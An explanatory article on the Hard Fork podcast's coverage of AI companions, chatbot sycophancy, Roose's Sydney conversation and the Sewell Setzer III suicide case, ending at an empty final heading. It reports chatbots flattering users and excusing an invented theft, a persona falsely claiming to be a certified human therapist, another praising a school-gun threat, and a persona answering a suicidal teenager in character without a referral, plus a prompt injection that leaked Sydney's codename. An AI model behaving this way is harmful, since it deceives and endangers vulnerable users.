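# Hard Fork on AI companions, chatbot harms and sycophancy

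## The podcast, its hosts and the chatbots they covered

*Hard Fork* is a weekly technology podcast from The New York Times. Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at the paper, and Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, hosted it from October 2022 to 18 September 2026. They spent most of that run on artificial intelligence and often returned to people's attachment to chatbots and the harm that can follow. They covered AI companions, which are chatbots with a lasting name, personality and memory that a company offers as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. They also covered the death of Sewell Setzer III, a teenager who had used one, and a 2025 update that made ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, flatter its users.

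Neither host set out to cover AI. In *Leaving The Times*, Roose recalled pitching a three-host show about cryptocurrency, meme stocks and the metaverse, which the paper turned down. The two got their chance when Kara Swisher left her Times podcast and its feed became available. The name "Hard Fork" is a crypto term for a rule change that splits a blockchain in two. ChatGPT came out a few weeks after the first episode. In *What was Hard Fork?*, Newton (2026) wrote that soon after trying it, the hosts began to take large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next) "extremely seriously". Roose remembers a decision to cover AI "pretty much exclusively", which slightly overstates the change, since they also kept covering TikTok bans, headsets and prediction markets.

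Roose had been a Times columnist since 2017, according to Roush (2026) in *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*. In 2020 he had hosted *Rabbit Hole*, an eight-part audio series on internet radicalization, so he was already familiar with the question of how software affects its heaviest users. Newton had been a reporter at The Verge and had never worked for the Times.

Roose and Newton left *Hard Fork* because they wanted to own what they made. Their run ended in September 2026, and NPR (2026) announced their new show, *Machine Gods*, on 16 September. It began in October and runs twice a week. The New York Times resumed *Hard Fork* that same month with Max Read as guest host. Below, "the hosts" always means Roose and Newton.

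### The Sydney conversation

In February 2023 Microsoft was testing a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing, and testers were posting screenshots of odd replies. On Valentine's Day Roose spent about two hours testing its limits. He asked it to describe its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that a person hides. The chatbot said its name was Sydney, told Roose it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The Times published the transcript, which was about 10,000 words long. Roose told The Ringer (2023) that he would not call the exchange romantic, but his interviewer described it as "unilaterally romantic".

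The conversation drew attention immediately. The hosts discussed it on 17 February in The New York Times' *The Bing Who Loved Me + Elon Rewrites the Algorithm* (2023). Two days later The Daily, the paper's main news podcast, reran the whole episode as its *Sunday Special* (2023), after having Roose on twice that week. Myers (2026), in *A Brief History of Podcasts Talking about A.I*, still included the episode among the landmarks of four years of audio about AI.

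The mockery came just as fast. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, told Roose in a headline that it was a chatbot, and complained that Times readers could not learn from him what these models were or how people used them. It also pointed out that the chatbot had not named itself, as many people thought. "Sydney" was Microsoft's codename for the product, which had leaked through a prompt injection attack (a message written to make a model ignore or reveal its instructions). Newton thinks the ridicule showed commentators straining to deny that anything important was going on. That dismisses the critics too quickly, because they were right about the codename, and it should make anyone wary of reading a hidden self into the transcript. But Roose was still right to worry that a large company had released a product that could, after a long enough conversation, press a married man to leave his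 wife. It makes no difference to him whether the chatbot had a self.

Within days Microsoft capped Bing conversations at five exchanges. A year later, in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose reported that the complaint he now heard most about chatbots was that they were too boring, and he suggested that the backlash might have helped make them so. He was judging his own influence, and companies that hoped to sell chatbots to businesses had enough reason to tone them down without him. The effect on how chatbots responded to questions about Roose was easier to trace. Chatbots learn from the web, which was now full of articles linking him to Sydney's downfall. Longreads selected his later account of how other chatbots had turned hostile when he asked them about himself.

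### How a companion app works

Companion apps sell much of the warmth that the big companies were trimming away. At the bottom sits a language model of the same general kind that runs ChatGPT. What turns it into "Anna" or "Marcus" is mostly text that the user never sees. Each time the user sends a message, the app assembles a package for the model. It contains:

- the persona, a written description of the character the chatbot is to play, often with a backstory
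- notes from the app's memory, such as the name of the user's sister or last week's bad job interview
- the most recent part of the conversation, and the new message

The model writes the reply that best continues all this, and the app shows it to the user and saves whatever seems worth keeping. The model usually retains nothing between messages. The app stores the facts elsewhere and feeds them back in, which is why a companion can recall a birthday from March but forget something more recent. This also lets the company replace the model while keeping the companion's name, face and memories, so it can seem to the user that a friend's personality has changed overnight.

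Some apps add a voice by turning speech into text and the reply back into speech. The New York Times' *Hard Fork* devoted its episode of 10 May 2024 to Roose's month with 18 AI companions, and Newton interviewed one of them, Turing, on air. Roose had made Turing with the app Kindroid and given the character an interest in Stoic philosophy. Alex Cardinell, the founder and chief executive of the companion company Nomi, also came on the episode to explain the business. These companies commonly offer a free version and charge a subscription for more messages, better memory or extra features. A subscription business earns more the longer its customers stay, so these companies have a reason to make their companions both good and hard to leave.

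A companion chatbot that keeps reminding its user that it is software is a poor companion, but it sometimes ought to break character and say so, or point the user to a crisis line. The model has to detect these moments from text alone, even though it has been instructed to stay in character.

People open a general assistant such as ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet or understand a lab result, and it has a default manner but no life story. The line between assistants and companions has never been firm, though. In November 2023 OpenAI began letting users build custom chatbots, and Roose made one that gave investment advice in the spirit of his late grandfather. By May 2024 OpenAI had given its assistant an emotive voice that the hosts called flirty. When the company replaced the older ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested that they missed the old one's behavior, and The New York Times'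 *Hard Fork* treated the outcry as a sign of deepening emotional relationships with chatbots. A definition of companions based on what the company is selling will miss these users, who had not signed up for one.

Besides attachment, another hazard is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he plans to put his retirement savings into a restaurant, though he has never worked in one. A sycophantic chatbot would praise his courage instead of asking how many months he could cover the rent with no customers. Some plans deserve praise, but a sign of sycophancy is that the answer changes with what the user seems to want to hear while the facts stay the same. Sydney did almost the reverse when it kept pressing its declarations on a man who was trying to change the subject. The hosts discussed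 sycophancy in an episode on what The New York Times called the dangers of AI flattery.

### The episodes

The table lists the main episodes on these subjects. Most *Hard Fork* episodes had two or three segments, and the table gives the titles of the relevant ones.

| Date | Segment | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2023 | The Bing Who Loved Me | Roose's conversation with Sydney |
| 16 February 2024 | The State of A.I. | How chatbots changed in the following year |
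| 10 May 2024 | Meet Kevin's A.I. Friends | Roose's 18 companions; the business behind them |
| 17 May 2024 | OpenAI's Flirty New Assistant | GPT-4o and its emotive voice |
| 30 August 2024 | Kevin's A.I. Reputation Rehab | Roose's attempt to change what chatbots said about him |
| 25 October 2024 | Segment on Character.AI | The death of Sewell Setzer III and the lawsuit |
| 2 May 2025 | The Dangers of A.I. Flattery | ChatGPT's sycophantic update; Meta's companions |
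| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 Backlash | Users who missed the old ChatGPT |
| 22 August 2025 | Meta's Missing Morals | A Meta policy that allowed chatbots romantic role-play with children |
| 3 October 2025 | ChatGPT Goes to Therapy | A psychotherapist who treated ChatGPT as a patient |
| 17 October 2025 | California Regulates A.I. Companions | The first US state law on AI companions |
| 31 October 2025 | Character.AI's Teen Chatbot Crackdown | The company's decision to bar under-18s from its companions |
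| 23 January 2026 | Will ChatGPT Ads Change OpenAI? | Advertising and user trust; how Anthropic shapes its chatbot's character |
| 3 April 2026 | The Future of Addictive Design | Verdicts against social media companies, and what they mean for chatbots |
| 10 July 2026 | Do Social Media Bans Work? | Age limits and teenagers' safety online |
| 28 August 2026 | Meta Shifts the Blame | Meta's settlement over addictive platforms and children |

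The early entries draw heavily on Roose's own experiences. From the summer of 2025, the hosts rely more on other people's findings. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters came on to discuss an internal Meta document he had obtained, and much of the other material comes from legislators and juries. The list includes the social media episodes because in April 2026, after two juries had held platforms liable for harming young users, the hosts asked whether the same reasoning could apply to AI chatbots. The New York Times' *Hard Fork* reported that by late August Meta had agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over claims that its platforms endangered children. That settlement concerned Facebook and Instagram and did not resolve any questions about AI companions.

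### Interests, approach and evidence

Both hosts had ties to the companies they covered. Roose's employer, the Times, sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, as Columbia Journalism Review noted, and the hosts discussed the suit on the air on 5 January 2024. Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and is one of OpenAI's main rivals. Newton discloses this at the top of his columns. Both ties gave the hosts a reason to be critical of OpenAI, so they matter most for the coverage of ChatGPT's flattery. They matter less for the coverage of Character.AI, which is neither a defendant in the Times's suit nor the employer of Newton's fiancé. The Sydney episode came ten months before the lawsuit.

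Access to AI executives was a subtler source of pressure on the show. Roose counted two interviews with OpenAI's Sam Altman, two with Anthropic's Dario Amodei and three with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and a show that wants such guests back has some reason to stay on good terms with them. Still, the hosts had weaker ties to the industry than some of their competitors. Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* mentions one podcast that OpenAI bought in 2026 for more than $100 million and others that venture capitalists host or produce.

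The hosts, Newton and Roose (2026), have since named their approach "AI realism" in *Introducing Machine Gods*, and say it carries on from *Hard Fork*. They place themselves between sceptics, who expect the flaws of language models to keep them well short of superintelligence, and accelerationists, who want the government to push the technology ahead as fast as possible. They promise to take warnings from inside the industry seriously without becoming "doomer *journalists*", and to ask what could go right as well as what is bad. They also list chatbots that may harm children among the public's reasonable anxieties. This is a fair description of the show's temper, but a middle position isn't necessarily right, and claims about any particular harm have to be judged on the evidence.

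That evidence comes in different forms. Roose's month with his companions was a self-experiment. He used the product and described what happened, as he had done with Sydney. A self-experiment can establish that a product is able to behave in a certain way, but not how often it does so with other people, and the person taking part is a journalist looking for a story. The reporting on Sewell Setzer III is a case report, a detailed account of one person with no comparison group. A case report can draw on months of messages to show what was happening in someone's life as the conversations went on, but it cannot by itself settle what would have happened without the chatbot. With ChatGPT's flattery, the hosts were observing a product in use. OpenAI changed the model for a vast number of people at once, users posted the results, and the company withdrew the change and explained itself. This evidence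 comes closer to showing that a design decision altered a chatbot's behaviour. The flattery's effect on the people who received it is much harder to see from outside, because most of those conversations are private.

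## Roose's month with 18 AI companions

For a month in the spring of 2024, Roose used six companion apps (Nomi, Kindroid, Replika, Character.AI, Candy.AI and EVA) every day. He created 18 personas and treated them as friends, giving each a name, a personality and a paragraph of shared history. Naomi was a sarcastic social worker in upstate New York who had known him since college and gone to concerts with him in their twenties. Peter was a therapist, Jared a fitness guru and Anna a trial lawyer. Roose told them about his days and, after a while, his worries. He also read Reddit and Discord forums for heavy users and talked to some of them.

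Some apps let several companions share a group chat. Roose posted photos of his outfits in one called Fit Check, shared gossip in Tea Time and asked for insults in Roast Me. A setting called back-channelling gave the companions access to each other's private conversations with him, so something he had told his AI therapist could turn up in a chat with his AI gym friend.

Roose changed the app, the persona and the topic together, so we can't tell from his month which of them made a conversation good or bad, though he thought Nomi and Kindroid ran on better models than the rest. He also found 18 relationships exhausting to keep up, a problem that someone with one companion wouldn't have.

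An exchange with his companions backstage before a talk won Roose over. The audience was bigger than he had expected, and he texted some of them for advice. One replied that he had done this before and that everyone in the room wanted him to succeed. On Hard Fork's *Meet Kevin's A.I. Friends*, Roose told Newton that the reply was generic and "misinformation", but made him feel better.

Peter also impressed Roose. When Roose said he was anxious about a work project and asked for an assessment, Peter described a tension between Roose's desire to be vulnerable and his need to impress others. That description would fit nearly anyone who hosts a podcast, so it is weak evidence that the app understood him. The comfort backstage is better evidence, because he claimed only that he felt better.

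The failures were frequent and often funny. Claire, on EVA, invited Roose to play chess and announced checkmate as her first move. Alyssa, whom he had written as a Burning Man regular, reminded him of the time he took mushrooms and saw the Singularity in a slice of pizza. Ayla, on Replika, sent him a love poem after he had told her to act like "just a friend". Once he came back to Tea Time to find two of his companions in the middle of an erotic role-play.

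With his wife's permission, Roose also tried romantic companions, and he disliked nearly everything about them. Some apps offered him a girlfriend and then tried to sell him nude pictures of her. Claire sent so many messages about being lonely that he deleted her. Roast Me mostly failed. Anna's best effort was that he posted embarrassing TikToks. He suspected the companies had trained their models to stay positive whatever he asked for.

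### The conversation with Turing

Newton found the same weakness much faster by lying to Turing, Roose's all-purpose best friend on Kindroid. The model received only a transcript of what Newton said, so it couldn't detect his sarcasm, and it kept mistaking him for Roose. Newton first said he had built an orphanage with his bare hands and would soon convert it into condos. Turing said it was proud of him and suggested ways to handle the criticism. When Newton asked whether Turing would tell him if it thought his intentions were bad, it said that of course it would.

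Newton then asked for an example of Roose helping someone. Turing came up with a fundraiser that Roose had supposedly organised for a neighbour's medical bills. Newton said that Roose had spent the money on a trip to Hawaii. Turing said it hadn't known that, and added that "everyone has their moments". When Roose protested that his friend was turning against him, Turing vouched for him again and said that friendship isn't about judging every action.

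This is a clearer case of sycophancy than ordinary flattery would be. Turing accepted Newton's accusation without asking for evidence, then excused the theft for Roose's sake. It agreed with both men at the expense of a sick neighbour who wasn't there. A good friend would have doubted the story or been appalled by it. When Newton asked for tips on financial crime, Turing told him to stick to lawful activities, but it didn't disapprove of the theft it had accepted as true.

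The model may have forgiven Newton partly because it was playing along. His claims were absurd, and Roose had written Turing as a loyal old friend. A few minutes of trolling can't settle the question, but a user who confessed a real misdeed to Turing might well be forgiven just as easily.

The episode came out almost a year before a ChatGPT update drew news coverage for sycophancy. Later in 2024, Roose said in Pioneers of AI's *Hard Fork's Kevin Roose thinks AI can help you talk it out* that AI friends "tend toward sycophancy" and that he had needed to program some disagreement into his. By then he had dropped most of them but kept Turing.

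Newton also complained about invented memories. Turing told a long story about getting lost with Roose in Yosemite, and Newton said a companion reminiscing about adventures they had never had might make him lonelier.

### The interview with Nomi's chief executive

On the same episode, Cardinell described Nomi users who don't fit the stereotype of the lonely young man, including people caring for a parent with dementia, widowed and divorced people, a man with stage-four cancer, and people working out whether they were gay. He had no exact figure for active users' time on the app but estimated "multiple hours per day". Most of them chose the romantic setting over friend or mentor. Cardinell said this was partly because people also go to a romantic partner for friendship and advice.

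Roose asked why companions he had told to be friends kept flirting with him. Cardinell suggested that a model trained not to reject its users' advances and to make them feel loved may, as a side effect, start making advances of its own. This could happen whether or not the company planned to keep users hooked.

Earlier in the interview, Newton had asked what Nomi does when a user mentions thoughts of self-harm. Cardinell said the company trusts the companion to respond well because its memory of past conversations may show whether the trouble is stress at work or something worse. He said users in that state don't want a scripted response, but the companion could still suggest a helpline if it stayed in character.

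Newton found it absurd to prioritize staying in character. Cardinell answered that the user has come for a friend, and sometimes a friend should give a hug and say it will be all right. Newton objected that Cardinell is a human being, and a human being can notice when someone has begun to make a plan, and can step in. Cardinell conceded that there was a good argument for showing crisis resources outside the companion's reply, so that the companion could stay in character.

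This concession undoes most of his case, because the fear of spoiling the illusion is no reason to leave out a helpline number if it can appear next to the chat. Trusting the model was also a weak policy. Cardinell admitted later in the interview that Nomi's memory still had gaps, and listeners had just heard a companion on a rival app fail to identify who was talking to it. He also said only what Nomi could do, and didn't promise to do it.

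He also said that, contrary to what people assume, users are "almost never" replacing humans with AI, because companions usually fill a gap where there is no one.

### Roose's verdict and a critic of the genre

Roose wrote in his column that the companions were, on balance, a positive addition to his life, though he vastly preferred his human friends, who care about him without being programmed to. He thought companions were best used for practice, the way pilots use flight simulators. He worried that some people would grow too attached and miss out on human relationships, and he didn't want the biggest AI companies to build such products. He predicted that millions of people would form intimate relationships with chatbots over the next few years.

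Roose knew he was the wrong person to test AI companions on. He had a stable marriage, close friends and a loving family, and he never forgot that he was talking to computers. He also knew he would write a column about the month. Someone with nobody else to text before a talk might get far more from the same message, or might come to need it, and Roose's experience is a poor guide to either.

In *My AI Boyfriend*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, the novelist Lauren Oyler objected to this kind of article. She complained that writers on AI companions use the "loneliness epidemic" to explain nearly everything, and that their kindly tone hides a wish to put "dorks, the bereaved, and the mentally ill" on display. She argued that people think they're in love with unsuitable characters all the time, so loneliness doesn't explain much. She didn't name Roose, who mostly put himself on display.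 But his column does mention the loneliness epidemic, and he imagines a reader asking who "besides incels and shut-ins" would want this.

Oyler's essay also belongs to the genre, since her editor had asked her to get an AI boyfriend. She made one on Replika, called him Matt and found him boring. When her friends dared her to tell Matt she hated him, she did and felt guilty. Something similar happened to Roose backstage, as each of them knew nobody was there but had the feeling anyway. Oyler also wrote that chatbot relationships are making the loneliness epidemic worse, but neither her time with Matt nor Roose's month could establish whether they are.

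### What controlled studies have found

Roose wrote in 2024 that there was little research on the long-term effects. There is much more now, beginning with a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. They registered their questions in advance and paid participants $100 each, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

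On average, people finished slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. The comparisons between groups are more reliable. After controlling for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. Those who discussed personal topics ended up lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. All these differences were small, with regression coefficients between 0.03 and 0.11.

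Fang and colleagues also found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjusting for how they started. Participants chose how long to use it, so this doesn't show that heavier use caused the harm. Someone whose month was going badly may have talked more. Hardly anyone in the trial was a heavy user by the standards of a companion app. The average was 5.3 minutes a day and the maximum was under 28, whereas Cardinell described hours of use.

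A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), included the missing comparison. It had 183 people either chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The Replika group did no better or worse than the word-game group on loneliness or social health. Among Replika users, those who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported bigger effects on their relationships with family and friends, and those who most wanted company tended to see it that way. These links are correlations, but they suggest that a man who has plenty of friends and always remembers he is talking to software will feel these products' effects less.

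The most informative trial varied the chatbot's warmth. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to openly eager for a relationship. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points.

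But the warm versions increased attachment, leaving people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Roose wrote that he would be "a little sad" to delete his companions, which, given these results, looks like an ordinary reaction to a month of daily use.

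Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot's warmth had no effect on people's emotional health or their social health, which covered loneliness and social ties. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed British politics. Practice with a friendly chatbot did not improve people's social lives in this trial or the Replika one, so Roose's flight simulator idea has little support so far.

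The best results for companions come from shorter periods. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), followed people through a week of daily sessions and found that loneliness fell after each one. Loneliness was significantly lower than in a control group on four of the seven days. The control group also grew less lonely over the week, so the companion mainly added relief after a chat, much like Roose's backstage. Texting with a person may help more. In a study described in the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), daily texting with a randomly assigned peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

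Two studies from late 2026 make Cardinell's claim that companions almost never replace people look doubtful. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, about half of them for two weeks and the rest for one day. The two-week group ended up a tenth of a standard deviation less lonely than the one-day group and saw people in person more often. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the break ended.

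Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and some reported asking relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from ChatGPT. If a tool for recipes and work problems can displace human contact, a product that offers friendship could plausibly do the same. The result is fragile, though, because everyone knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey. Mood and general well-being also didn't change.

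None of these trials had anyone spend hours a day with a romantic companion. The nearest evidence is *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study that surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. As Roose feared, people who kept up intense use, or kept confiding in their chatbots, reported lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person statistically accounted for most of the link. But the study measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so it can't show which came first. For example, a user whose friends had moved away that year would have less company, feel worse and perhaps talk to Character.AI more.

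## The death of Sewell Setzer III and the case against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old ninth grader in Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. Since April 2023 he had been talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users create personas and chat with ones other people have made. His favourite was an unlicensed imitation of Daenerys Targaryen, a queen from *Game of Thrones*, whom he called Dany. Roose (2024) reported the case on 23 October in *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?*, and the hosts of Hard Fork discussed it two days later in *The Elon-ction + Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (2024). Both the column and the episode gave the number of the US crisis line, 988, which takes calls and texts.

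Roose learned of the case from Laurie Segall, a former CNN journalist who now runs her own media company. Both interviewed Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia. Segall was the episode's guest, and the show played tape from her interview with Garcia. The reporting also drew on chat logs, excerpts from Sewell's journal, court filings and the police report. Garcia, a lawyer, was about to sue, and Roose described her interview with Segall as part of a media tour timed to the filing. Much of the evidence therefore reached the reporters through one side of a lawsuit, which doesn't make it false, but Character.AI might have chosen different messages.

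### What the reporters found

Roose wrote that Sewell knew he was talking to software, and a line above every chat reminded him that everything the characters said was made up. He grew attached anyway and messaged Dany dozens of times a day. Some of the chats were romantic or sexual, and in others the chatbot played a friend who listened to his problems. His grades fell, he got into trouble at school, and lost interest in Formula 1 and in playing Fortnite with his friends. He wrote in his journal that he liked staying in his room because he began to detach from "reality" and felt more at peace.

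Setzer's parents noticed that he was absorbed in his phone and assumed he was using social media. Garcia recalled on Hard Fork that when she asked whom he was texting, he told her it was just an AI bot, and she was relieved that it wasn't a stranger. After he became withdrawn, his parents sent him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. According to Garcia's complaint, the therapist didn't know about the app either and blamed social media. Garcia learned what the conversations contained only after his death, when the police called her.

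Character.AI lets users rewrite a chatbot's replies, and the company told Roose that someone, presumably Sewell, had edited some of the more sexual and graphic replies in the chat logs. Most of the replies were not edited, though, and Roose had similar conversations on his own account.

### A persona that stayed in character

Sewell told Dany that he was having thoughts of suicide. The persona tried to dissuade him in character as Daenerys, telling him not to talk like that and that it wouldn't let him hurt himself. It didn't say that it was software, end the conversation or direct him to a crisis line. Discouraging him was better than encouraging him, but because the discouragement came from the character he was attached to, it gave him another reason to keep talking to Dany without giving him one to talk to his mother.

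Character.AI had no crisis pop-up when Sewell died. By October, the company had begun showing one to some users whose messages contained certain keywords. Roose and Segall both discussed self-harm in test chats and never saw it. Their tests can't show how often it failed to appear, but two reporters looking for it should have found it easily.

The app also had no parental controls or special protections for children. It accepted users from the age of 13 in the United States, and Roose said on Hard Fork that a 14-year-old and a 24-year-old got the same experience. The company wouldn't tell him how many of its users were under 18, but its catalogue suggested that many were. People had sent 176 million messages to one persona, a male best friend with a secret crush on the user.

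Segall tested other personas. A "psychologist" told her it was both a certified mental health professional and a human behind a computer. When she raised this with Character.AI, the company said it was making its disclaimer more specific. She told a "school bully" she was going to take a gun to school. It urged her to be careful, then called her brave and said it was curious to see how far she would go. On the May episode, Newton had drawn out the same sycophancy by confessing to invented misdeeds.

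Newton thought the standard disclaimer gave users little information, since people make things up too. He suggested a more honest one would describe a language model predicting whatever reply would keep the user opening the app. The models do predict text, but he offered no evidence that the company had trained them to maximise visits. The simpler explanation for most of these failures is that the app was selling chatbots that played characters.

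Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on chatbots at Google and left in 2021. Shazeer said that large companies saw too much "brand risk" in launching anything fun. He also said he wanted to push the technology ahead now, "not in five years, when we solve all the problems". On the episode, Roose summarised Shazeer's view that AI for medicine needs great care because a mistake can hurt a patient, while a companion that makes something up does little harm. Newton replied that many of the most profound conflicts in people's lives are with their friends. Shazeer's argument also overlooks the kind of error Dany made, which was to keep playing a role when a child needed something else, rather than to say something false.

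After Roose asked for comment, Character.AI promised a clearer warning that the user was not talking to a real person, a notice after an hour on the app, and a longer list of terms that would trigger the crisis pop-up for minors. In a later statement to the podcast Machines Like Us for its episode *Is a Chatbot Responsible for her Son's Death?*, the company said it had also narrowed the range of characters that under-18s could find and was planning parental controls. The one-hour notice would affect ordinary use, because the average user already spent more than an hour a day on the app. But a pop-up does not change how the persona behaves. The hosts replayed Nomi's chief executive defending the priority of preserving the persona, and Roose said companies that took this view were clearly in the wrong.

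### Did the chatbot cause his death?

Near the end of the episode, Newton asked how persuaded the two reporters were that the relationship played an important part in Sewell's decision. Segall had no doubt that Sewell believed he was leaving the real world to join Dany. She did not attribute his death to a single cause, but she thought he would have had a "much different outcome" if he had never encountered Character.AI.

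Roose said he agreed but made a narrower claim, that the chatbot Sewell had turned to for help made it harder for him to get any because it tended to stay in character. He said suicide rarely has a single explanation and that Sewell might have struggled without the app. Newton said he couldn't know from the outside why anyone would end their life, but he thought the reporting showed major safety failures. He also thought anyone building such products should now expect outcomes like this one.

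Newton's answer is the easiest to defend, because it depends only on safeguards that were visibly missing. Roose's is plausible, though a teenager who sees a phone number on a screen may not call it. To defend Segall's, we would need to know how Sewell's life would have gone without the app. Her best evidence is the journal, which he wrote for himself with no lawsuit in mind. In its last entries, he described Dany's fictional world as the real one and the place where he belonged.

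The order of events also helps her case. Garcia said Sewell had been a good student who played basketball and had friends. He had a childhood diagnosis of mild Asperger's syndrome but no serious mental health problems before he used the app. Garcia alleged he became addicted within a couple of months of downloading it. But a boy who was becoming depressed for some other reason might also have withdrawn from his friends and found a chatbot easier to talk to, and his attachment to it could then have deepened his depression. A diary and chat logs can't show which of these happened.

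People had messaged Roose that day to ask what he would have said if fantasy books had made the boy want to leave reality. The comparison is useful because teenagers have always lost themselves in invented worlds and very few die as a result, so absorption alone is a poor explanation for his death. But Sewell told Dany what he was thinking, and a chatbot, unlike a novel, can respond by directing a user to someone who could help.

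Newton also asked why Sewell had been able to get a gun in the house. Roose said the family had believed it was out of his reach. Newton cited studies finding that a gun in the home makes an adolescent three to four times as likely to die by suicide, and said it infuriated him that the country accepts this. The research behind that figure is far stronger than anything then available on teenagers and AI companions. Even so, the chatbot may also have contributed to Sewell's death. He might have lived if the gun had been locked away or if Dany had sent him to a crisis line.

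More than 20 million people used Character.AI, and the public learned about Sewell because he died and his mother went public. Nobody was collecting stories of teenagers whom a chatbot had comforted on a bad night. We can't infer from one case how common either experience is. Bethanie Maples, a Stanford researcher, told Roose that she didn't consider AI companionship inherently dangerous, but saw evidence of danger for users who were depressed, chronically lonely or going through change, as teenagers often are. Sewell's case fits that pattern. It also shows that a child could disclose suicidal thoughts to a very popular product and receive no referral to a human being, which was reason enough to fix the product.

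### Garcia's lawsuit

Garcia sued in federal court in Orlando the week the column came out. The defendants were Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, the two founders, Google and its parent, Alphabet. Google had rehired Shazeer and De Freitas that August and licensed the start-up's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion, according to Garcia's complaint. A Google spokesman told Roose that the company had not used any of the technology in its own products.

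Her claims included wrongful death, negligence, defective design, failure to warn, unjust enrichment, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. She accused the company of using addictive features and steering teenagers towards sexual conversations to keep them on the app. Besides damages, she wanted the technology off the market until it was safe for children.

Section 230, a US law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Garcia's lawyers had previously sued social media companies on the theory that their products were defective. Roose thought this theory might work better against a chatbot, because the company's own model generates the text. He also reported that critics regard such suits as a moral panic or a cash grab.

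In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida mostly denied the defendants' request to dismiss the case (*Order*, 2025). When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. The court therefore did not decide what caused Sewell's death.

Character Technologies' main defence was that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive what its chatbots produce. The court agreed that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights but was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its personas to video game characters, which courts do protect. The judge replied that it had not explained how the two were alike in the ways that matter. Video games communicate somebody's ideas, and the company had not shown why words strung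 together by a language model do.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, called this analysis cursory and pointed out that courts had rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The group has a point, since people use these personas much as they use interactive fiction, and a ruling against the company could restrict what adults may read. But the court left the question open. In *In lawsuit over teen’s death, judge rejects arguments*, Payne (2025) accurately reported for the Associated Press that the judge had rejected the defence "at least for now".

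The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service, so the law on defective products didn't apply. The court partly agreed, allowing Garcia to sue over the app's design, such as its failure to check ages or its chatbots' imitation of human mannerisms, but not over the ideas its personas expressed. A missing crisis pop-up looks like a design fault under that test. A persona that answers a suicidal boy in character is harder to classify, because the instruction to stay in role is part of the design, but the reply could count as an expression of ideas.

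To support her claim of deception, Garcia said that Sewell lacked the maturity to understand that Dany wasn't real, but Roose wrote that he knew. A trial might have tested these accounts. Both may be partly right, since the journal suggests that Sewell could have known he was typing to a program and still believed that the character existed somewhere.

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the claims against Google proceed because Garcia had alleged that Google supplied technology and computing power the app needed to run. The court dismissed the emotional distress claim, and Garcia dropped Alphabet as a defendant.

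On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court they had reached a settlement in principle. Duffy's CNN report, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, said the settlement covered Character.AI, both founders and Google, and that the defendants had also settled four other cases. According to Dawn, those cases came from Colorado, New York and Texas, and the filings did not disclose the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explained that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or ask to reopen the case. The case ended without a jury weighing the evidence on causation or a higher court reviewing the free-speech ruling.

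### New rules and verdicts

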